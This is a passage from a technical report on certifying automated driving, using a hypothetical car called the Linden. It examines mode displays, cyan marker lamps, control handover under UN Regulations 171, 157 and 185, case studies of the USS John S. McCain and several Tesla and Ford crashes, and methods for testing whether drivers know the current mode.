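These figures come from direct comparisons between the groups. Drivers who saw both displays also rated their awareness lower than those who saw only the boxes, which suggests that the combination was too cluttered.

The effect on safety is less clear. Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events in the study's summary, with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. The type of display had no significant direct effect on success. In a further analysis, Wang and colleagues found that all three displays were linked to more successful takeovers indirectly, through higher awareness. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended, and having just avoided a pedestrian might well have raised their ratings. With 12 drivers per display, the experiment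 also had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

Darkness had a larger effect than any display. At night, drivers had about 0.6 seconds less to spare and succeeded less often. The article's discussion describes night drivers as more aware and suggests that they were more vigilant, but its results table reports lower awareness at night.

Certifiers should worry most that displaying the planned path increased drivers' trust in a car that was failing to see hazards. There was no clear evidence that it made their responses worse, but these drivers had practised with a silent failure beforehand and then met six more on a single drive. A driver who has seen correct green lines for 5,000 kilometres may not question the next one. An applicant who wants credit for such a display should have to show that drivers notice when the planned path is wrong, not only that they like or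 trust the display.

The boxes have a similar weakness. In a silent failure, they help only if the driver notices that one is missing, which is harder than noticing something that appears. So neither display can replace the driver's duty to watch the road in Assist. Both can still help in ordinary driving, because a driver who sees the planned path bend towards the next lane has time to intervene.

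### Lamps for people outside

People outside the car see none of these displays. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026), the US road safety agency NHTSA proposed on 23 October 2026 to allow, but not require, exterior marker lamps that show when an automated driving system is in control. A car could have four to eight cyan lamps, at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground. They would shine steadily while the system drives and nobody in the car has to watch the road, and turn off when someone has to watch it. The comment period ended on 25 November.

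The UN's lighting experts are working on an international regulation for ADS marker lamps. In October 2025 several of them supported lamps visible from all directions, for pedestrians as well as the police (GlobalAutoRegs' *SAE J3134 Automated Driving System (ADS) marker lamp* (2025)). Draft specifications from June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, set the intensity of front lamps at 50 to 300 candela by day and 10 to 125 at night, and prohibit manual switching. The minimum mounting height is 25 cm, so a lamp at 30 cm would meet the UN draft but not the American one. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a working draft from an international group of lighting experts, left several questions open in September, including which vehicles to cover and how to define day and night.

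The first full draft reached the UN's lighting working party in October 2026. Japan wanted to finish it quickly, but the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the turquoise colour (GlobalAutoRegs). Under one set of proposals, the lamps would stay off in countries that prohibit them. Mercedes-Benz tested turquoise lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025 (Potter, *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*). It was also the first company permitted to test them in Germany (Interia Motoryzacja, *Turkusowe światła obowiązkiem w autach. Mają jedno konkretne zadanie*).

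The drafts can differ on when the lamps should be on. During a takeover request, the Linden keeps driving for up to ten seconds while its driver is supposed to take control. The UN proposals tie the lamps to whether the system is performing the driving task, so the lamps would stay on. Under the American proposal, they would arguably have to go out, because the driver is no longer allowed to look away. A manufacturer that sells the same car in both markets might need different lamp logic for each.

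There is little evidence that the lamps improve safety. NHTSA has not quantified a benefit and considers the available information insufficient to make the lamps compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) lists social acceptance, easier traffic enforcement and the passage of emergency vehicles as reasons for having them. Enforcement is the most convincing reason, because a police officer who sees a Linden driver reading at 100 km/h has no other quick way of telling whether this is legal. A pedestrian at the kerb needs to know whether the car will stop, and the lamp does not show that. Other drivers might even cut in front of a marked car because they expect it to brake.

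### Motion as a signal

Pedestrians already get much of this information from the way a car moves. In 2016, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume so that the car appeared to be driving itself. Their 67 participants generally managed well when they met the car at a crossing or roundabout. They had trouble when it moved into the crossing just as they were about to step out, a problem that a lamp showing who was driving would not have solved.

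In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out quickly and correctly. The two properties can conflict because the most efficient route is often the most expected one, but it may at first look the same for several goals.

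Let *C* be the cost of a path, such as its length, and assume that observers expect efficient movement. Dragan and colleagues score the predictability of a whole path as

predictability = exp(−*C*)

so the cheapest path to a known goal is the most predictable. For legibility, suppose the vehicle has travelled from its start *S* to a point *Q*. Let *V*(*Q*, *G*) be the cost of the cheapest path from *Q* to a possible goal *G*. The observer's belief in that goal is then

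P(*G* | path so far) ∝ P(*G*) × exp(−[*C*(path so far) + *V*(*Q*, *G*) − *V*(*S*, *G*)])

The expression in square brackets is the detour that the vehicle would have made if *G* were its goal. The larger the detour, the less likely the goal. The legibility of the path is the average belief in the true goal *G*\* over the whole journey of duration *T*, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(*G*\* | path up to *t*) (*T* − *t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ (*T* − *t*) d*t*

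For example, a car in an empty yard faces two gateways, both 10 metres ahead, one 3 metres to the left and the other 3 metres to the right. It is heading for the right one, but a pedestrian at first considers both equally likely. The car can drive straight to the right gateway, or first veer to a point 3 metres to the right and 4 metres ahead and then straighten up. If paths are compared only by their length in metres, ignoring turning, the pedestrian's belief after the first 5 metres is as follows.

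| Path | Total length | Detour if the goal is the left gateway | Detour if the goal is the right gateway | Belief in the right gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the gateway | 10.44 m | 1.40 m | 0 m | 80% |
| Veering right first | 11.00 m | 3.04 m | 0.56 m | 92% |

Veering makes the goal clearer, but its predictability score is only 57% of the direct path's. How clear it makes the goal also depends on which goals the pedestrian has in mind. If there is a third gateway 9 metres to the right, the pedestrian's belief in the correct gateway after 5 metres is 58% for the direct path and only 36% for the veering path. The pedestrian would think the third gateway more likely, because the veering car seems to be heading for it.

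R171 requires a manoeuvre to be "predictable and manageable for other road users", but those road users seldom know where the car is going. They usually need something closer to legibility, which a certifier should test by stopping a recording early and asking observers what the car will do next. Turn signals help, and R171 normally requires a car to signal for at least three seconds before it crosses into another lane.

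Exaggerated steering is seldom a good way to signal intent in traffic, because it takes up other people's space. Braking early is safer. A car travelling at 30 km/h that brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop for a pedestrian. If it brakes half as hard, it needs about 23 metres, so it has to start braking 1.4 seconds sooner and reaches the crossing 1.4 seconds later. The earlier start lets the pedestrian see the car slowing at a distance where a car that was not going to stop would have no reason to brake.

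## Handing control between system and human

The transfer of control takes a few seconds after the Linden displays "Take over now". During that time, the car could stop steering before the driver starts, even if the car is working as designed and the driver believes they are responding correctly. At 130 km/h, a car travels 72 metres in two seconds without steering. Requirements for the individual modes do not cover this gap, so the transfer needs separate requirements.

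The system's logic and the human's understanding have to match on who controls the vehicle now, which functions are being transferred, when the transfer takes effect, and what happens if nobody responds. Two pilots settle much of this by speaking. One says "You have control", the other answers "I have control", and the first keeps flying until the answer comes. A car can also keep driving until it detects a response, but a hand on the steering wheel is weaker evidence than a spoken answer that the human has taken control.

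### USS John S. McCain, 2017

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was approaching Singapore through heavy traffic. The helmsman was controlling both steering and speed from a touch-screen console. At about 5:19 the commanding officer saw that the helmsman was struggling and ordered the lee helmsman to control the speed from the next seat.

While carrying out the order, the crew also moved the steering to the lee helmsman's station without realising it. The transfer centred the rudder, which the helmsman had been holding one to four degrees to the right to stay on course, so the ship began to turn left. His wheel no longer had any effect, and he reported a loss of steering. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship had never lost its steering, which still worked from the lee helmsman's station in the next seat.

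The transfer of speed control went wrong as well. The ship's two propeller shafts had separate throttles, which the crew had not linked. When the commanding officer ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft. The right shaft stayed at its 20-knot setting for another 68 seconds, which turned the ship further left.

About three minutes after the helmsman's report, sailors in a compartment at the stern gained control of the steering and the lee helmsman corrected the throttles, but it was too late to avoid a collision. The destroyer crossed in front of the tanker Alnic MC, which struck its side. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

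In 2019 the NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It also found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. A contributing factor was the ship's use of a backup steering mode, in which one station could take control without the other's agreement.

Certifiers should allow either station to take control without the other's agreement, because the sailors at the stern must be able to take the steering if a fire or a hit disables the bridge. An alarm should sound at the station that loses control. The console should also name each function it is transferring, and the rudder should stay where it is until the new operator moves it. With these changes, the helmsman would have known at once which station had the steering, and the ship would have stayed closer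 to its course.

### R171's escalating warnings

Under R171, the driver remains responsible throughout, so a supervised system never holds legal responsibility that it could hand back. In practice, however, the system has been steering, and the driver may have stopped watching. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union sets a deadline for each step in regaining the driver's attention.

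| Latest time after the driver looks away | Distance at 130 km/h | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 181 m | Eyes-on request: a visual message, normally with sound or vibration |
| 8 seconds | 289 m | A more intense request, always with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | 469 m | Direct control alert: the driver must take over steering, or steering and speed |
| 18 seconds | 650 m | Driver unavailability response: the car begins to bring itself to a safe stop |

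A driver could therefore travel about 470 metres before the direct control alert (5 + 3 + 5 seconds) and about 650 metres before the car begins its unavailability response (5 + 3 + 10 seconds). If the car then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 163 metres to stop.

These figures are upper limits for one uninterrupted look away, because the regulation sets only the latest time for each step. A manufacturer may give the warnings sooner, skip stages or start with the direct control alert. The car may slow down in the meantime. But a driver can be inattentive for much longer by glancing up between messages. A look at the road can count as renewed attention after as little as 0.2 seconds, in which the car covers 7 metres. The manufacturer must have a strategy for repeated glances away, such as an immediate new request. A certifier should test this strategy with a driver who looks up briefly every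 four seconds.

A separate, slower sequence applies when the driver lets go of the wheel but keeps watching the road. The first request may come after ten seconds, the stronger one ten seconds later, and the unavailability response ten seconds after that. At 130 km/h, the car travels nearly 1.1 km in those 30 seconds. The 2024 text left the requirements for hands-free driving blank, so the limits for a hands-free system have to come from a later series of amendments.

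The driver can end an eyes-on request by looking at the road and a hands-on request by touching the wheel. To end a direct control alert, the driver must take control without assistance. The alert has to instruct the driver to "immediately resume either lateral, or lateral and longitudinal unassisted control", so the message must make clear whether the driver must take over only the steering or the speed as well. The Linden's draft message does not meet this requirement. When Assist drops to Stand-by at a limit, the display shows "Steer now", but Assist has also stopped controlling the speed, so "Drive now" would be accurate.

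If the driver still does not respond, the car must come to a safe stop. A car that can propose or start lane changes must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a motorway when doing so is safe. If this happens more than once in a journey, the driver cannot switch the system on again until the car is next started.

### The transition demand in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (R157) covers systems such as Pilot, which allow the driver to look away. The version with the first series of amendments (United Nations, 2023) says that the system must keep driving during a transition demand. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it.

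If the driver does not take over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop in the safest place it can reach. Except after a severe failure, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre. R157 requires this wait because the driver may have been reading. R171 sets latest times instead, because its drivers should have been watching all along.

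For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event even if nobody responds. At 110 km/h the Linden travels 306 metres in ten seconds and needs another 117 metres to stop at 4 m/s². The demand must therefore begin at least 423 metres before the exit, and earlier if the car has to change lanes or brakes more gently. For an unexpected event, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event.

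The demand that the driver take over must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration from the start. Within four seconds it must become more urgent and, if the car is moving, include a signal the driver can feel, such as vibration. Any film or game on the car's own screens must stop at once. Even if the road clears, the demand ends only when the driver takes over or the minimum risk manoeuvre begins, so the driver does not have to guess whether it still applies.

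R157 also requires the system to check whether the driver is available before any demand. The system must start a demand if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must consider the driver unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a conscious movement, have confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning for up to 15 seconds before it starts the demand. A driver who loses consciousness at 130 km/h could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or almost 2 km, before the manoeuvre begins, even at the earliest permitted moment. R171 allows far less time, but a car under R157 can handle the traffic without the driver.

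Ten seconds is enough time for many drivers to resume control, but not for all. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so when nothing urgent was happening. In an earlier study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after a takeover. Because drivers can take the wheel long before they regain full control of the car, a certifier should look at how well they drive after a takeover as well as how quickly they take over.

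### Readiness checks in the 2026 rules

UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) covers automated driving systems more generally. Governments adopted it at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs), but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) still called it a draft in its notice of 30 July. It will count as adopted under the treaty unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of that notice, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

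A parallel global regulation has similar provisions. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a system that relies on a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe, controlled state. China's new national standard, published the same day as the UN notice, also requires a minimum risk manoeuvre if the fallback user fails to take over. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

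"Ready" is harder to define. One test in R185 is where the user has looked. An April 2026 proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have changed "a driving task relevant area" to "the driving task relevant area". Its accompanying guidance divided this area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Depending on the situation, looking at one of these zones could be enough. R171, by contrast, excludes the instrument panel. If a glance at the panel were enough under R185, a fallback user could pass by reading the takeover message without looking at the road. A certifier should require a look through the windscreen in every case, and also in the mirrors before a lane change.

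Other parts of the transfer remain unresolved. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) submitted change requests, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. They pointed out that the text does not clearly define when a transfer started by the system begins, and proposed that an early notice, such as "Motorway ends in two minutes", should not count as the start. This is sensible, because otherwise the time allowed for the transfer could run out while the user is still writing an email.

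The same group wanted to replace a requirement for contact with the steering wheel. Under its proposal, the user would have to be physically able to operate the controls and have shown an appropriate response. Contact is weak evidence that a driver is ready, since a sleeping driver's hand can rest on the wheel, and being within reach of the controls is even weaker evidence. The proposal therefore depends on what counts as an appropriate response. If the user is not suitably engaged when the time runs out, the system would have to end the transfer, bring the car to a safe state and tell the user why. If the user started the transfer, the system could instead continue driving.

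They also proposed that the system reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and increase it again if the car's response becomes unsafe. Merat's results suggest that this could help during the first half-minute. But sharing control this way makes it harder to know who is in control, and at Nagoya an autopilot that worked against the pilots' inputs helped cause a crash. If a certifier allows gradual transfer, the driver should be able to feel when the car is adding its own steering, and a firm input from the driver should override the system's, except perhaps when it would immediately cause a collision. R157 already lets the system reduce or suppress the driver's input in that case.

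The driver also needs to know when control has fully passed to the system. R157 requires a visible message if the system does not start on request and a dedicated signal for as long as it is active. A diagram proposed for the R185 guidance, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, places an "available" state within standby, in which no feature is driving, although the system may be checking whether it could. A lit Pilot button in the Linden means only that Pilot is available. The soft tone and the steering wheel light should therefore start only after Pilot has begun to steer. If they started when the driver pressed the button, the driver could look away too soon.

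The working group for the next phase planned its first meeting for 7 to 11 December 2026. It has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments, so a manufacturer designing a car now cannot rely on any of these proposals becoming law.

### Partial override

A system can remain partly active after a person intervenes. Under R171, for example, it may keep assisting during an override as long as "priority is given to the driver input", but R157 handles the same inputs differently.

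| Driver's input | Supervised system (R171) | Automated system (R157) |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Speed control stays off until the driver restores it, but steering assistance may continue | The car slows down. The system switches off if the driver is holding the wheel; otherwise it keeps steering and issues a transition demand |
| Accelerates harder than the system | Speed control gives way and later resumes | The system may give way. It switches off if the driver is holding the wheel; otherwise it issues a transition demand |
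| Steers | Steering assistance gives way to a force of no more than 50 newtons | The system switches off if the driver is holding the wheel and the input passes a threshold of force and duration |

R157 requires thresholds that prevent accidental pedal inputs from triggering a transition demand. The off switch must also be protected against accidental use, for instance by needing a double press. When the system switches off, the driver must be in control of the steering.

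The Linden's mode table does not meet these rules because it ends Pilot whenever the driver brakes or accelerates, even if nobody is holding the wheel. Suppose a driver reading a book held in both hands sees brake lights ahead and stamps on the brake pedal. Under the Linden's table, the car would brake but stop steering, whereas under R157 it would brake just as quickly and keep steering while it asked the driver to take over. The designers need to correct the table, and they should extend their earlier repair for accidental nudges on the accelerator to both pedals.

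A supervised system can mislead its driver more easily, because it may keep steering after the driver has overridden its speed control with a pedal. In April 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and reached for it while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the speed control. His Model S ran through a junction at about 100 km/h and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver later testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal and blamed the driver alone, because he had been pressing the accelerator.

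A driver who feels the car steering has good reason to think that the rest of the system is working, although this driver was not watching the road and a car that brakes against its driver's foot can be dangerous. The requirement should treat braking for obstacles as a separate function. If pressing the accelerator suspends it, the car should immediately give the warning "Car will not brake", with a sound if the driver is looking away.

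### When nobody starts the transfer

In an earlier Tesla crash, in March 2018 in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h), killing the driver. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash. In 2020 the NTSB found that the probable cause was the system's limitations together with the driver's failure to respond. It attributed that failure to distraction, probably by a game on his phone, and to overreliance on Autopilot. It also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash.

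If that driver had let go of the wheel and looked away six seconds before the impact, a system using the latest times R171 allows would have issued its first requests only one second before the impact. R171 bases the timing of warnings on how long a driver has been inattentive and does not require the system to consider how close the danger is.

The NTSB also investigated two crashes in early 2024 that involved BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free assistance system. Mustang Mach-E cars using the system struck stationary cars on motorways at night in San Antonio, Texas, and Philadelphia. Three people died. In January 2025 NHTSA reported that Ford had designed the speed control not to respond to stationary objects detected when the car was travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, to limit false braking. This design leaves the driver to recognise the danger, possibly without any request to take control.

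A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops from 130 km/h in about 147 metres. At that speed, a car that uses all the time R171 allows travels 181 metres before its first eyes-on request. If the driver looks away when a stationary car is 181 metres ahead and the system does not detect it, the request comes at the moment of impact. For each hazard that a supervised system cannot handle, the applicant should have to show that the system's attention warnings come early enough for the driver to respond. This may require the first request to come within two or three seconds at high speed, or a lower maximum speed.

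### Handing down to supervised assistance

When an automated system stops driving, it could give the driver full manual control or switch to supervised assistance, which keeps steering while the driver watches. Under R157, "there shall not be an automatic transition" to any function that provides continuous steering or speed control. Emergency braking stays on, and corrective steering may fade out gradually. R171 has a similar ban that applies when a driver switches off a supervised system.

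Industry has opposed the ban in R157 since at least 2020. That November, the parts suppliers' association CLEPA and the carmakers' association OICA proposed allowing continuous assistance to start automatically after the automated system ends (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020)). The version in force since January 2023 kept the ban. In December 2025 Germany and the United Kingdom proposed letting automated systems fall back to assisted driving under the new general regulation (document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*). Governments have now put transitions between automated and assisted driving on the agenda for the next phase of work on R185.

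There is a reasonable safety case for handing down. Drivers steer less steadily just after a takeover, and lane-keeping assistance could stop a small mistake from becoming a crash. It would also spare them a sudden switch to fully manual driving. But the car would feel almost the same after the transfer. In the Linden, a driver who missed the change from Pilot to Assist would still feel the wheel turning by itself and might go back to reading. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* warns that drivers already tend to treat assisted systems as if they were automated. Attention warnings would eventually alert such a driver, but the car may travel hundreds of metres first.

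The ban is the better default, because a driver who has to steer is unlikely to think the car is still steering. Applicants for an exception should have to show that drivers who take over with assistance drive more safely and know just as reliably that they must watch the road. A comparison of steering alone would favour assistance even if half of the drivers did not know they had to watch the road.

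The Linden goes from Pilot to Stand-by, where the driver can press the Assist button after taking control. It keeps both buttons unlit until then, because a driver who has just woken up to a loud alarm and a vibrating seat may press whichever button is lit to stop the alarm and vibration. This risk counts against allowing the driver to press Assist during the takeover request, even though an applicant could argue that the transition would not be automatic because the driver chose it.

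## Testing whether people know the mode and can predict the system

The Linden now has a steering-wheel light, plain messages and rules for handing over control, which should keep its drivers aware of the mode. Only a trial with drivers can show whether these measures work. The testers have to find out what participants believe, which they cannot observe directly, and should preferably do so before the participants realise what the trial is testing.

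A driver may know the rules for Pilot and Assist and still be wrong about which one is on. A trial therefore has to check both whether the driver knows how the modes work and whether they know the current mode. It also has to check whether the driver can say what the car will do next.

### Participants, briefing and scenarios

The participants should resemble the people who will use the car, including those most likely to misunderstand it. Recent experiments often don't meet this standard. Wang and colleagues exposed 48 drivers to silent failures in a simulator, but the drivers were 23 to 42 years old, and all owned a car with driving automation or said they knew such systems. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested 24 people aged 23 to 36 from a university community, and warn against generalising from them.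 The Linden's sample should include people over 70, people who have never used adaptive cruise control, and drivers who have just switched from another make.

Participants should get the same briefing a customer would get. If the trial starts with a half-hour lesson, a good result applies only to drivers who have had that lesson. One group should get no briefing, because some people will rent the car and drive it without one.

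The scenarios should focus on mode changes that the driver did not command. In the Linden, the lane markings could end so that Assist drops to Stand-by, or the air could cool towards 3 °C so that Pilot requests a takeover. The testers should mix these with long stretches in which nothing changes, or participants will soon guess that every question follows a change.

### Three kinds of measure

| Measure | Example in the Linden | Main advantage | Main weakness |
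|---|---|---|---|
| Questions during a pause | The simulator freezes, the screens go dark, and the driver names the mode and their own duty | Records the belief while the driver holds it | Interrupts the drive and reveals what the testers care about |
| Questionnaire | After the drive, the driver states what each mode requires | Cheap enough for large samples | Depends on memory, hindsight and how people read the questions |
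| Behaviour | Cameras record gaze, hands and failures to intervene | Works on the road without interrupting anyone | Has many causes besides mode confusion |

A questionnaire that tests whether drivers know the mode needs questions with right and wrong answers. George and colleagues asked drivers to rate from 1 to 10 whether they understood the car's behaviour. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) includes drivers' ratings of how risky each takeover felt and whether they had enough time. Such ratings help compare how designs feel to use, but a driver who is certain that Pilot is on when the car is in Assist could still give the highest rating for understanding.

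Gaze is objective but hard to interpret. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study of 34 people in which drivers concentrated on the road when driving manually and looked longer at the car's tablet display when the automation drove. It also cites an earlier study in which drivers directed 75% of their gaze at the road in manual driving and 41% in automated driving. A Linden driver in Assist who looks at the road only 41% of the time may think Pilot is on, or may know the car is in Assist and be bored.

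### Why behaviour can mislead

Plum and Shi, of Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, set out this problem in general terms in a conceptual paper, *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (2025). Their example is a driver who answers a spouse's text message while using a system that requires supervision. The driver may believe that the car needs no supervision, or may know the mode and decide that the message matters more. The driver is confused about the mode only in the first case. A confused driver may also behave correctly, by luck or because the interface nudges the driver into it.

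Suppose that 200 people drive the Linden in Assist and 20 of them think it is in Pilot. Sixteen of those 20 pick up a phone, as do 27 of the 180 who know the mode. A tester who treats phone use as a sign of confusion would count 43 confused drivers, or 21.5%, when the true figure is 10%. The count includes 27 people who are not confused and omits four who are. A clearer display might help the 16, but the 27 already know the mode and need better driver monitoring or a penalty.

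Plum and Shi know of no standard measure of mode awareness in cars and recommend combining several measures. In the Linden trial, researchers could pause the simulator shortly after a driver picks up a phone and ask which mode is on. They should also pause it for some drivers who are behaving well, to find the four whom the cameras miss. Plum and Shi don't estimate how often each explanation applies, so the size of the error in existing studies is unknown.

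*Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) describes an on-road study in Gothenburg that shows how this ambiguity arises in practice. The researchers recruited 16 people who regularly used adaptive cruise control and did not work in the car industry, and briefed them much as a dealer would brief a buyer. The participants drove a modified Volvo with manual, supervised and automated modes for about 45 minutes, while a hidden driver in the back seat played the part of the automated system.

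Five of the 16 participants took their hands off the wheel in the supervised mode, although the researchers had told them to keep them on. This happened 11 times, and in two cases the participant's hands hovered by the wheel as if to test the system. Kim and colleagues could not tell how many of the other cases were due to confusing the modes, misunderstanding the briefing or wanting to see what would happen. Three participants were unsure of the mode after a takeover request, and two of them had expected the car to return to supervised assistance. With so few people, three out of 16 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 46%, so the study is better evidence that these errors occur than of how often they do.

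### Mode confusion in a production car

The Dutch infrastructure ministry is considering whether to include human factors in type approval, and had two institutes try different methods. *Who is driving?* (de Goede, Cleij and colleagues, 2025), published by the road safety institute SWOV, notes that type approval does not yet seriously consider the quality of the interaction between driver and system. SWOV searched the manuals and owners' forums of two production cars for confusing features, reproduced these in a virtual-reality simulator, and paused the drive to ask participants about the mode.

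In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (2025), van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues at the research organisation TNO adapted a standard on hazards that arise without any failure (SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality"). They read the owner's manual of a BMW 740d, drew a diagram of its modes, and listed ways in which each message between car and driver could go wrong. They then drove the car on roads near Düsseldorf to check their analysis. Its modes ranged from manual driving to Personal Pilot, which takes over the driving in motorway queues at up to 60 km/h.

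Hands-free assistance started only when the driver let go of the wheel, after the dashboard showed that it was ready. From the manual, the team had expected it to start automatically. The green steering wheel lights that the manual described for the assisted modes also stayed dark, although the team had switched them on in the settings.

In the most instructive event, which lasted a few seconds, Personal Pilot had just started when the queue ahead moved off and the car signalled the driver to take over. He pushed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond. It ignores the pedal when it detects no grip on the wheel, and his hands were touching the wheel too lightly to be detected. TNO considered this consistent with R157. On another drive, the display showed that Personal Pilot was "ending soon", without a countdown. The driver took this for an early reminder, but the takeover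 request followed suddenly.

The Linden could surprise its drivers in the same way, because its designers have been told to keep Pilot on when a driver presses a pedal without holding the wheel. A driver who responds to "Take over now" by pressing only the accelerator needs an immediate message, such as "Hold the wheel". TNO suggests a spoken or other audible warning for the BMW.

TNO used its own testers as drivers instead of recruiting a sample, calculated no rates, and studied only two of the car's mode transitions in detail. Other testers responded well to takeover requests when there was no urgent need for the pedals. The method is therefore good for finding scenarios to use in a trial, but it cannot replace the trial. TNO also suggests that an authority could avoid running its own experiments by asking the applicant for "irrefutable proof" that a possible fault does not occur, but no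 applicant could provide that proof for a fault that depends on what drivers believe.

### A prediction test

A prediction test measures directly what the aviation rule asks for. The testers freeze a scenario and ask, "What will the car do next if you do nothing?" For the Linden, the driver could choose among four answers:

- It carries on as it is.
- It asks me to take over and keeps driving meanwhile.
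- It stops steering at once.
- It slows down and stops.

The driver answers once with the displays dark and then again with them visible. A driver who is right only the second time can read the displays but had not read them while driving. The testers then let the scenario run, or consult the verified logic, to find the correct answer.

A driver who guesses among four answers will be right 25% of the time on average, provided that each answer is correct equally often. If "It carries on" is correct in 14 of 20 scenarios, a driver who always gives that answer scores 70% without understanding anything. The testers should therefore balance the scenarios, or compare the score with the best score that a single repeated answer could achieve. A score corrected for chance is

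(share correct − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

With balanced scenarios, a driver who gets 14 out of 20 right has a corrected score of (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 60%. The testers should also report each scenario separately, because an average of 90% could hide one scenario that almost everybody gets wrong.

Participants can predict movement by drawing the path they expect the car to take. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes ways to measure the error in these predictions and proposes comparing the car's path with recordings of human drivers. The comparison takes fewer resources, but it only shows that the car drives like a person, and such a car may still do something its own driver did not expect.

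### Why confident errors should count more

A driver who is unsure of the mode can look at the display or keep watching the road, but one who is wrongly certain that Pilot is on sees no reason to do either. The scoring should reflect this difference, so the testers ask each participant to divide 100 points among the four answers according to how likely each one seems.

Let *pᵢ* be the share of points on answer *i*, and let *oᵢ* be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The penalty, known as the Brier score, is

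penalty = Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

| How the driver divides the points | Penalty if the favoured answer is right | Penalty if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25 on each answer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70 on one answer, 10 on each of the others | 0.12 | 1.32 |
| 100 on one answer | 0 | 2 |

Under this rule, participants do best on average by stating their real beliefs. Someone who is 70% sure, and considers the other answers equally likely, can expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying so and 0.60 for claiming certainty. If two drivers each know the answer in 14 of 20 scenarios, one who admits ignorance in the other six has an average penalty of 0.23, while one who is certain and wrong in all six has an average penalty of 0.60. A simple count of correct answers could give both drivers the same score.

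A survey of American car owners shows that misplaced certainty can be common. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, asked 1,487 people whether their cars had adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. According to a catalogue, both were standard on every car, yet 17.1% of owners said they had no adaptive cruise control and 29.4% said they had no lane keeping. About three-quarters of all owners were very or fully confident in their answers. Confidence was slightly higher for lane keeping, even though more owners were wrong about it. Real knowledge may have been worse than these figures suggest, because the right answer was always "yes" and the survey could not identify owners who had guessed correctly.

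Drivers who admit ignorance can still be unsafe. Mohammad and colleagues cite a study in which misinformed but confident drivers made more lapses and errors, while uninformed drivers, who tended to be less confident, drove in riskier ways. Doubt also helps only if the driver has time to resolve it. When a Linden driver has only two seconds to start steering, "I don't know" should count as a failure, even if the answer earns a good Brier score.

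### How many participants

Suppose that 30 people drive the Linden and none of them confuses the modes. If the true share of confused drivers is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 30 this gives 9.5%, so the trial is compatible with nearly one driver in ten being confused. A quick approximation is 3 ÷ *n*.

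| Participants, none confused | 95% upper bound on the true share |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One confused driver among the 30 raises the bound to 14.9%. The bound applies only to the population from which the sample came. If 30 of 300 participants are over 70 and none of those 30 is confused, the bound for drivers over 70 is still 9.5%.

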